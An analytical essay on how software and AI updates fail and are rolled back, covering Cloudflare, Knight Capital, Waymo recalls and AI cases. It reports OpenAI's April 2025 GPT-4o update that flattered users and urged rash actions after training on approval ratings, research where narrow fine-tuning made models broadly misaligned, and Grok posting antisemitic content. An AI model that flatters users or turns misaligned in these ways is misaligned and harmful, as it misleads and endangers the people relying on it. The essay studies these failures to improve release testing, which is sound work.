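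*McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* (Prince, 2010) describes one of the best-known failures, an April 2010 update from the antivirus company McAfee. The update was meant to counter an attack on Windows computers, but it mistook an essential Windows file for a virus. McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing process, which makes this a failure of testing as well as of a fast release. The incident does not show how many urgent updates McAfee had sent out successfully.

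Cloudflare's bot file illustrates how much the missing successes could matter. The company sends out one file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. If one of them causes a major outage, the failure rate is roughly one in 100,000, far below the rate for hand-written fixes. The route could still be a bad design, because a single failure can bring down much of the network.

The published record also leaves out failures that nobody notices. If a hurried detection rule misses an attack, the company that wrote the rule may never find out. Post-mortems probably exaggerate how often fast releases fail, and they also make the failures look more obvious than they usually are.

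### Whether the fast route is worth having

The best argument for a fast update route is that attackers also move fast. In Rapid7's data, they took an average of three days to start exploiting serious flaws. The benefit of speed is easy to underestimate because nobody publishes post-mortems on break-ins that a quick update prevented.

Staged release also takes money and effort. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, argues that smaller companies have little reason to build it for every setting, because it slows both development and each later release. He accepts that the largest systems probably need it, and lists several large outages that began with a single change reaching a whole network. One of them cost the monitoring company Datadog $5 million in 2023, when its servers all installed the same operating system update within the same period. Spreading the servers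 across three cloud providers did not help.

A company of Cloudflare's size can stage an update in minutes. Automated checks detected both of its 2025 faults about three minutes after the first errors, so a first stage of five or ten minutes would probably have caught them. Even an hour of staging would take up less than 2% of the three days before a typical attack. Cloudflare concluded that releasing changes almost instantly is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Its response to the React flaw is good evidence for this, because it released the larger limit gradually even though attackers were an immediate concern.

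A fast fix also doesn't help much if it is incomplete. A 2021 newsletter from SANS, a security training organisation, links to a report of Google's finding that proper patching would have prevented 25% of the zero-days found in 2020. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Spending a few more hours checking that a patch fully fixes the flaw could prevent a second emergency.

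A company needs a way to apply a change everywhere at once when its whole service is failing. Restoring the December settings in stages would have prolonged the outage for the customers restored last. Those settings had also worked on the same servers less than half an hour earlier, so returning to them carried little risk. Few new changes have that kind of evidence behind them, even if they only switch something off.

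The November outage also affected Cloudflare's customers on the older proxy. They saw no error pages, but the bot-detection model gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites using those scores to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. A short first stage could have missed this problem, and a monitor that counted only error pages would not have detected it.

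## Small changes to an AI model that have large effects

The size of an edit to a model does not determine how much the model's answers change. A small edit might be one new sentence in a system prompt, one extra reward signal or a short round of training on a single subject. Small edits can have large effects in ordinary software too. One pattern in one field of a CrowdStrike file crashed millions of computers, but engineers could read that code afterwards and see why. A trained model uses the same weights to produce answers on every subject, so training meant to change one kind of answer can change others that nobody was considering, and nobody can yet rule this out by reading the weights.

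The total effect also depends on how many people use the model. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update it withdrew in April 2025, so even a small fault could affect many people. An update that gives dangerous advice to one user in 10,000 would give it to 50,000 people a week. A year later, when OpenAI announced a new default model for ChatGPT in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), it wrote that "small improvements make a big difference" at this scale.

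### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected users to find the changes fairly subtle. But the new version was noticeably sycophantic, trying to please people at the expense of honesty. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional dependence and risky behaviour.

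The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

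Changes that are harmless on their own can cause a fault when combined. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main training signal scores a frank answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 1.2 points to the flattering answer. The frank answer still leads by 1.8 points with any one change and by 0.6 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6, and training begins to favour it. The developer could test every change and every pair without finding the fault. Ten changes can be combined in more than 1,000 ways, so it is more practical to test the exact combination that will be released. OpenAI did this, but its tests did not measure flattery.

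| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the rollout |
| April 26–27 | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving |
| Late on Sunday, April 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | Began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | Published a detailed account |

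OpenAI released the update to everyone in about a day and then took two days to recognise the problem. Keeping the new version to 5% of users over that weekend would have exposed roughly 25 million weekly users instead of 500 million. But a smaller first stage would have helped only if somebody had been looking for flattery, and the earlier A/B test on a small group of users had not revealed the problem.

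### Why the checks missed the flattery

OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. None of the tests it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

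In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. This was weak evidence because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the model and to help judge it. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test of approval, whether or not its advice is good. Testing on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, but a longer test might have helped. The company later said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and overlooked how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

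The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable numbers and released the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

Simon Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over its testers. He is probably right about this update, but a developer that gave every uneasy tester a veto would release very little, because somebody will dislike almost any change in tone. OpenAI could have tried to find out what was bothering the testers. For example, they could have spent perhaps an afternoon writing 50 prompts in which a user is plainly wrong or about to do something rash, and comparing the old and new versions' replies.

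OpenAI does not blame haste in either of its statements. The update was planned and went through the usual checks. Testers had doubts about it, but OpenAI gave those doubts too little weight, and the other checks missed the fault. The emergency updates were the new system prompt and the rollback. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to build a test for sycophancy or to follow up the testers' doubts. A sycophancy test was feasible, because OpenAI published results from one just over three months later.

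### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality before each launch, and to block a launch over problems with any of them even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

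OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, released in August 2025, contained the first published sycophancy results. On a fixed set of conversations resembling real ones, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040, where lower is better. These scores may overstate the improvement because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. Early A/B tests are better evidence because they used a random sample of replies to real users. In those tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

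These figures also show that GPT-4o still flattered users after the rollback. The comparison used the most recent version of the model, months after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available until February 13, 2026. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model.

It is harder to tell how OpenAI has tested its default chat models for sycophancy since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, has no section on sycophancy, and neither does the August card for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. Both cards cover emotional reliance, which overlaps with sycophancy, but a test for it would not catch a model that praises a bad business plan. OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.5 Instant a few weeks after its launch, and Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates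 GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a remark that the new version improved on sycophancy. OpenAI therefore presumably still measures sycophancy, but outsiders can't check the results.

OpenAI has become better at announcing small updates, and users could learn much more about a routine update in 2026 than in April 2025. OpenAI described the first adjustment to GPT-5.5 Instant in release notes and announced another in June, which 9to5Mac covered in *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT's most-used model works again, details here*. For the August release, it published a full card that included tests on which the new models did worse.

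The promise to block launches is the most important one, and the evidence on whether it is kept is mixed. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card, reports that in simulated long conversations with difficult users, 9.9% of the new GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke OpenAI's policies on self-harm, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant difference. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in harmful replies in tests with real users. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

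This looks uncomfortably like what OpenAI had promised not to do, although its evidence was better than in 2025. This time OpenAI looked for harmful replies in the online test instead of relying on users' ratings. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, and the new model did better on them than the version OpenAI ran until late June.

Whether the online test could detect a rise in harmful replies depends on its size, which the card does not give. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the old model gives a harmful reply in 1% of those and the new model in 3%. If OpenAI tested each model on 100,000 conversations, it would expect one harmful case from the old model and three from the new, but there would be a 20% chance of seeing one or none from the new model. With a million conversations each, the expected counts would be 10 and 30, and OpenAI would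 very probably notice the difference.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed. Experiments on emergent misalignment isolate the effect of a single change. Researchers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of examples, and then ask it about other subjects. Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in 2025, when they found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated ones.

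*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on MASK, a separate test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The researchers then tried to correct the model by steering it, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it writes. They took this pattern, meant to promote honesty, from the original model. Two variants raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above where it had started, but left 24.2% and 20.8% of answers misaligned. A developer that tested the steered model only for honesty would have thought it better than the original.

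Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, investigated why the damage from narrow training spreads. They compared the model's internal activity before and after the training and found that it had shifted in similar ways for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions. This fits the idea that the training changes something the model uses on many subjects. They also varied the training schedule, but found no convincing schedule that taught the narrow task equally well without the broad damage.

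The damage is much greater on some questions than on others. Zhang and colleagues could predict the alignment scores on individual questions from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. If this works for other models and kinds of training, a developer in a hurry could use it to choose which questions to ask first.

These experiments do not show that ordinary updates often have such effects. The researchers chose harmful training data to produce misalignment, whereas a developer would normally try to remove such data. But thumbs-up ratings looked harmless, and a large training set can contain bad examples that nobody has noticed.

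An effect this large is also easy to find. If 40.7% of answers are misaligned, ten questions drawn at random from the same set have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one misaligned answer. But the test has to go beyond the subject of the training, because a developer that updated a model's financial advice and checked only that advice could miss most of the damage.

### When a better model gets old questions wrong

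Most regressions are less dramatic than emergent misalignment, and a rising average score can hide them completely. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a question that the old version of a model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Old version wrong | 130 | 170 | 300 |
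| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

An update can raise a model's accuracy on 1,000 questions from 70% to 76% and still produce 70 negative flips, which are answers that used to be right and are now wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide the negative flips by all the questions, which gives a rate of 7%. Later researchers often divide by the questions the old version got right, which gives 10% and is closer to what an existing user experiences.

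We can infer little about the number of flips from the two averages alone. The new version could have reached 76% by fixing 60 answers and breaking none, or by fixing all 300 of the old mistakes and breaking 240 answers, more than a third of the previously correct ones.

Updates break many tasks that the old model solved, even when they raise average accuracy. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Every update raised average accuracy, by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the old models had solved between 121 and 296 of the tasks that Sheng and Lu analysed, and each update broke between 17 and 40 of those. On a question about the loudest animal on Earth, the old version of Qwen correctly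 chose the blue whale, but the new one chose the howler monkey.

Some of these flips are probably not lasting losses of ability. Sheng and Lu asked each question once, with the usual randomness switched off, and a slight rewording might have brought the right answer back. If two equally good versions each have a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, about 90 in 1,000 answers will go from right to wrong by chance and another 90 from wrong to right. A developer can measure these chance flips by asking the old version the same questions twice, with normal randomness, and counting how many answers change. Only flips beyond that number are evidence against the update. The models tested had no more than nine billion weights, so the rates may be quite different for the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

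An update that barely changes a model's average score can still make it fail on many inputs it used to handle correctly. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found more of these "negative flips" when the new model was only slightly better than the old one, with rates above 60% in some cases. The highest rates probably came from tasks such as summarising, where they counted any drop in a continuous score as a flip. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a new model that makes few mistakes can't have many negative flips.

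If developers could predict which answers an update will break, they could test only those when time is short. Sheng and Lu tried to predict this from signals such as the new model's confidence and how differently the two versions rated the same answer. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, they could use the new model's confidence to distinguish a broken answer from an unbroken one 82% to 85% of the time, if they already knew which questions the old version had answered correctly. Without that knowledge, which developers usually lack for real conversations, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Other signals worked better for programming and difficult mathematics, but none worked best for every task.

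They also tried using the old version for the 10% of questions that the update seemed most likely to break. Only one of the three examples they describe showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The benefit was limited because the old version also gave wrong answers to questions that the new one would have got right.

### Regressions in ChatGPT's default model

OpenAI's cards record similar changes in a live product. The table shows how often successive versions of ChatGPT's default model broke OpenAI's policies on deliberately difficult tests in 2026. All the figures come from the August card, and OpenAI warns that they do not represent ordinary use.

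| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 16.4% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Gore | 39.6% | 20.3% | 17.3% | 23.5% |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 16.1% | 14.8% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| Emotional reliance, long conversations | 3.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 3.9% |

In its release notes, OpenAI described the May update as making answers easier to read and less reliant on bullet points. The failure rate on the sexual content test also fell, from 16.4% to 1.1%. OpenAI may have added safety training to the same update, so the drop doesn't prove that the change of style affected the model's safety. But readers could not have told from the release notes how much the model's behaviour had changed.

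Scores can also change because the test has changed. GPT-5.5 Instant failed the gore test 29.7% of the time in the May card, while apparently the same version failed 39.6% of the time in the August card. OpenAI cautions that its policies, grading models and test sets change over time. A developer that compares a new version's score with one published months earlier could easily see a regression that never happened or miss a real one, so it should run both versions on the same test.

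For the May card, OpenAI used McNemar's test to decide whether a difference between two versions was statistically significant. The test uses only the prompts on which the versions gave different results, and checks whether significantly more of those results got worse than got better. If results got worse on 20 prompts and better on 12, the difference would not count as significant, because a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time by chance. If results got worse on 60 and better on 60, the test would find no difference. Both findings are correct about the average, but the model may still have become worse for a particular group of users.

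A difference can also fail to reach statistical significance because the test was too small. In the May card, the failure rate on emotional reliance rose about sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.7%, but OpenAI described the two versions as largely comparable because the difference was not significant. The August figures suggest a smaller rise between the same two versions, from 1.3% to 3.5%. OpenAI would have had good reason to run more conversations before deciding, because the risk was so close to the one it had missed in 2025.

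### Whether every change needs a full evaluation

If neither the size nor the purpose of an edit reliably predicts its effect, it seems to follow that a developer should repeat every test after every change. OpenAI came close to this view after the April rollback, when it wrote, "There’s no such thing as a “small” launch".

The small number of public failures is a poor reason to skip tests for harmful behavior that users tend to enjoy, such as flattery. OpenAI is known to have withdrawn only one of its five major updates to GPT-4o, and users noticed that version because its flattery was extreme. A version half as flattering might have received even better ratings and stayed in service.

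A better objection is that longer testing would delay updates. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Instant on May 5, 2026, adjusted it a few weeks later, adjusted it again on June 24 and replaced it on August 6. It could not have kept close to this schedule if each version had needed an eight-week laboratory study before release. Some of those updates made the model safer. The June version cut failures on the self-harm test from 14.8% to 3.3%, and an eight-week delay would have left users with the worse version throughout July.

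A full evaluation would not have caught the April fault either, because it would have included only the tests OpenAI already had, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. In the earlier calculation, the existing automated tests had almost no chance of catching this fault (q close to zero), so repeating them would have delayed the update without preventing the fault. A few dozen new prompts testing for flattery would have been more useful than another month of the old tests.

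The evidence therefore supports running a broad set of quick tests after every change to the weights, but not repeating every slow one. Faults like emergent misalignment can appear on subjects far removed from the training, and a short test can find them if it covers enough subjects. The slow tests mostly measure dangerous knowledge and skills, which a little extra training is less likely to add. A developer still needs a good reason to rely on old results, whatever threshold the law may set for a material change.

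Some of OpenAI's reasons for skipping or replacing tests in August 2026 were better than others. It skipped one biology test because two of the three tests for its highest danger level had already come out below their thresholds. Reaching that level required a majority of the tests to meet their thresholds, so the third result could not have changed the decision. This reasoning is sound regardless of the size of the update.

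OpenAI also skipped its tests of whether the model could speed up AI research, because the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol performed similarly to the July version on several general capability tests. This reason is weaker, since similar averages can hide many changes on particular tasks, but it is reasonable if the July version was well below the danger level. OpenAI tested near-final versions of the new models for cyberattack skills and said it added no later training meant to improve those skills. As with the early snapshot in Anthropic's biology tests, this is probably good enough for a dangerous skill but would not be for honesty or flattery.

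When only a setting changes, the model's weights stay the same, so a developer has better reason to reuse earlier test results. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more computing power on each answer by working in parallel. OpenAI (2026) generally treated the safety results for GPT-5.5 as applying to both, but tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially affect a risk. For example, extra computing power might well help with a cyberattack, but it is less likely to make the model more flattering.

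## Containing a fault, repairing it, and going back to the old version

The owner of a faulty model can contain the fault, repair it, or roll the model back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Containment limits the harm without removing its cause, for example by switching off a feature or stopping a service in one city. A repair changes the model, or the software around it, so that the fault no longer occurs.

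There is a good argument that an emergency justifies containment or a rollback without full testing, but not a repair. A repair is new, and in ordinary software perhaps 10% to 20% of fixes have some fault. Containment mostly removes something, and a rollback restores a version that people have already used, often for months. In the earlier worked example, skipping the test made sense only if the chance of a serious fault was below about 3.3%, which may well be true of a rollback but is true of few repairs.

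Containment also reduces the harm done while the owner tests the repair. If it cuts the daily harm in that example by four-fifths, the owner should test any repair with more than a 0.7% chance of a serious fault.

The argument for rollbacks depends on the old version being safe, the owner being able to restore it quickly, and the restoration adding no new fault. The argument for containment depends on a similar assumption, which proved false at Cloudflare when engineers caused an outage by switching off a testing tool.

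### Knight Capital's failed rollback

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. In the summer of 2012 it was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had approved the programme only on July 3. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes in detail what went wrong.

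Knight sent orders to the exchanges through software that ran on eight servers. The software still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A setting on each order, known as a flag, had once turned Power Peg on. Knight planned to delete the function and reuse its flag for the new programme. From July 27 it installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed the eighth server and nobody checked the work.

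Power Peg split a customer's order into many smaller ones. It originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and didn't retest Power Peg. On August 1, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and triggered Power Peg, which kept trading without limit. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

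While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff tried to roll back the update by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This left those servers with the old code, including Power Peg, which new orders then triggered there too. The SEC does not say when they did this, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the rollback caused.

The old version had been safe for years only because no order used the flag. By August 1 customers were sending orders that used it, and rolling back Knight's software did not change those orders. A version's good record is evidence that it works under the conditions in which it ran, so an owner planning a rollback has to check whether those conditions still hold.

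Knight might have caught the mistake by trying the rollback on one server first. Its trades averaged almost 1,500 a second that morning, so anyone watching the output of a second faulty server would have noticed the problem almost at once. But Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it, and its staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted trades were coming from.

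Disconnecting the program from the market would have been much safer, because it would have worked whatever the cause of the fault. The program handled about 1% of American share trading, so a morning without it would have annoyed customers, but it would have cost far less than the $10 million a minute Knight was losing. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An automatic cut-off would have been better still. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed the limit within about a second.

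Knight also had a chance to prevent the loss before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 an internal system sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The fixed launch date probably mattered less than it seems. Comparing the files on eight servers takes minutes, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it, with or without a deadline. Knight installed the code in stages over several days, but the flagged orders presumably could not arrive before the programme began, so the early stages could not reveal the fault.

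*SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a commentary published on jrvarma.in four days after the order, ranks the failure to retest Power Peg in 2005 as the worst of three failures, followed by the decision to leave unused code in place and then the missed server. This is a reasonable account of where the fault came from. The commentary is less convincing when it disputes the SEC's criticism that the order program lacked its own controls. It argues that code called only by other code need not repeat earlier checks, but comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones doesn't repeat an earlier check, and it could have limited the loss whichever mistake had caused it.

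### How long Grok's old instructions stayed live

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it began praising Hitler and repeating antisemitic claims. According to xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally restored old instructions. The update changed the software that feeds Grok its instructions but did not change the language model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that the restored text led the chatbot to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

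The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI then paused Grok's public replies, although people could still talk to it privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The pause was well targeted, because the fault did the most harm in public replies.

A developer can restore an old set of instructions in minutes, so most of the 16 hours must have been spent noticing the problem, investigating it and deciding what to do. When developers call a rollback fast, they usually mean the technical step. But users are exposed to the fault from the moment it goes live, so the delay before anyone decides to act can matter far more to them.

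The first public explanation also differed from the later one. On July 9 Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The two explanations are compatible, since instructions to copy the tone of a post would make a chatbot easy to manipulate. Pausing the replies did not require a correct diagnosis, but a developer working on a repair from the first explanation might have spent weeks training the model to resist its users and left the old instructions in place.

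xAI said afterwards that it had removed the old code, "refactored the entire system" and begun publishing the chatbot's system prompt. Removing the old code was close to a rollback, and a short test would probably have been enough. Refactoring means reorganising code without intending to change what it does. It is a much larger job with more room for new mistakes, and with the public replies paused there was little reason to hurry it.

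The harm at both Knight and xAI began when something old came back into use by accident, so an older version is not necessarily safe. When a developer rolls back a chatbot, the version with a good record is the whole combination of weights, system prompt, filters and settings that last ran together. Restoring last month's prompt while keeping this month's weights creates a combination that may never have been tried.

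### Whether Waymo's school bus repair worked

Waymo runs taxis driven by AI software. When it decides that the software has a safety defect, it files a recall with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its filings give separate dates for containing the defect and repairing it.

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the new method interacted badly with an older feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights could now calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on before the lights went off.

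Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and on October 30 a safety committee decided to release a hot fix outside the normal schedule. Although the fix was urgent, Waymo kept its usual checks when validating it. Waymo then installed the fix in stages between November 5 and November 17, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. By then police had issued 12 citations linked to the fault, but it had caused no collisions.

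A rollback might have been quicker. The fault appeared only with the August release, so the version before it would presumably have waited for the bus. But the August release had been in wide use since mid-September, and going back would have undone any other improvements it made. The filing does not mention a rollback, so outsiders can't judge whether Waymo had a good reason to reject one.

Waymo could also have contained the fault. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked it to stop driving while school buses were picking up or dropping off children. Waymo would have lost a few hours of business on school days. It relied on the repair instead, and its cars were still on Austin's roads at those times in January 2026.

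In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. The count alone does not prove that the repair failed. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the repair was complete, while the inquiry began almost a year afterwards, and Waymo's fleet had grown in the meantime. Most of the incidents could therefore have happened after the repair even if cars were passing stopped buses much less often. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

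At least one later incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus's signals were on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

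So the repair may have fixed the fault Waymo found, while its cars kept passing school buses for other reasons. Stopping the service at the times Austin requested would also have prevented the January incident, because the cars would not have been near the buses. An owner that has found one cause of a harm should be slow to assume it is the only one, especially if containment would cause little disruption.

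### Waymo's pauses on freeways

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones, and this time the company contained the fault before it had a repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates up to June. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) give the November dates.

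| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| From April 20 | Waymo reviewed these events and restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes |
| May 19 | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
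| June 16 | Waymo began installing a software repair |
| June 25 | Waymo began returning to freeways |
| November 5 | Three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| November 11 | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo later stopped freeway rides in every market |
| November 19 | Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, with the repair still in development |

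Restricting freeway driving contained the fault because a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a freeway construction zone. Waymo could do this within a day of the May incidents, before it knew the cause, and passengers could still travel on ordinary streets.

The problem returned after Waymo lifted each restriction. Waymo ended the April restriction after improving how its cars recognised and responded to closures, but a few weeks later cars still drove between cones. The broader June repair helped the software recognise construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Three cars entered the closure on Route 101 nineteen weeks after the return to freeways began.

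An owner can impose a restriction with little testing, but lifting one needs the same testing as any other release, because it exposes people to the repair for the first time. The restriction has also removed the main reason to hurry, since users are no longer exposed to the fault. Waymo had four weeks between the May halt and the first installation of its repair, so these repeated failures are hard to blame on an emergency. A halt does create commercial pressure, since the company loses rides every day.

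California's motor vehicle department now requires evidence that Waymo's software reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before its driverless cars can return to the state's freeways. If the department wanted 95% confidence that a car enters a closed zone in fewer than 1 of 1,000 encounters, the rule of three would require about 3,000 encounters without an error. Those encounters would have to include ramps, cones, moving work crews and anything else the cars are likely to meet. Waymo can collect some of this evidence safely because it still tests on freeways with trained people behind the wheel.

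The SEC criticised Knight for similarly narrow repairs. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a checklist item, but did not ask more broadly whether its other systems could send out wrong orders, as one of them did ten months later.

Containment can also be too narrow. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on May 6, Waymo calls these limits an interim remedy and says it is still developing the final one. SFist (2026) reports that about two weeks later Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston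 and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas. The first limits had evidently left too many flooded roads open, but Waymo could restrict the cars further without waiting for new software.

The best objection to pausing a service is that people may switch to something more dangerous. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that holds on freeways and passengers go back to driving, a long halt could cause more injuries than it prevents, especially since Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from its cars' entries into closed lanes. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, many of them on slower streets, and it may be a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster, such as a car hitting a road crew at full speed. The objection is a good reason to end a halt promptly once the tests are done, but a weak reason to skip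 them.

Some faults don't require a halt because the repair is ready by the time the owner reports them. On the same day as the November freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall over police hand signals at junctions, after a collision in which an officer had been briefly hidden from the car's view. It had finished the software update for that fault on November 6. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled 4,488 driverless vehicles, its whole fleet.

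### When there is no old version to go back to

Waymo could not have fixed its construction zone problem by rolling back to an older version. The recall covered software going back to March 2022, so the company apparently had no earlier version that could drive on freeways without the fault. This is common when a fault is old but newly discovered, and the owner then has to rely on containment until the repair is ready.

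Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can delete the file from its own website but not from other people's computers or from sites that have copied it. A repaired version will reach users who want the fault fixed, but someone using the old one to write malware has no reason to replace it. Filters do not help much either, since anyone running the model can leave them out. Testing for dangerous abilities therefore matters more before releasing downloadable weights than before updating a hosted chatbot. Unlike ChatGPT's users, ordinary users of a downloaded model can go back to their saved copy without asking the developer if an update makes the model worse.

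After a regime change, the old model is the faulty one, so a bank whose credit model failed in spring 2020 had nothing to gain by restoring the 2019 version. It could contain the fault by using an overlay or lending more cautiously while it waited for new data. A rollback could still help if the bank rushed out a new model that turned out to be even worse, but it would only bring back the original problem.

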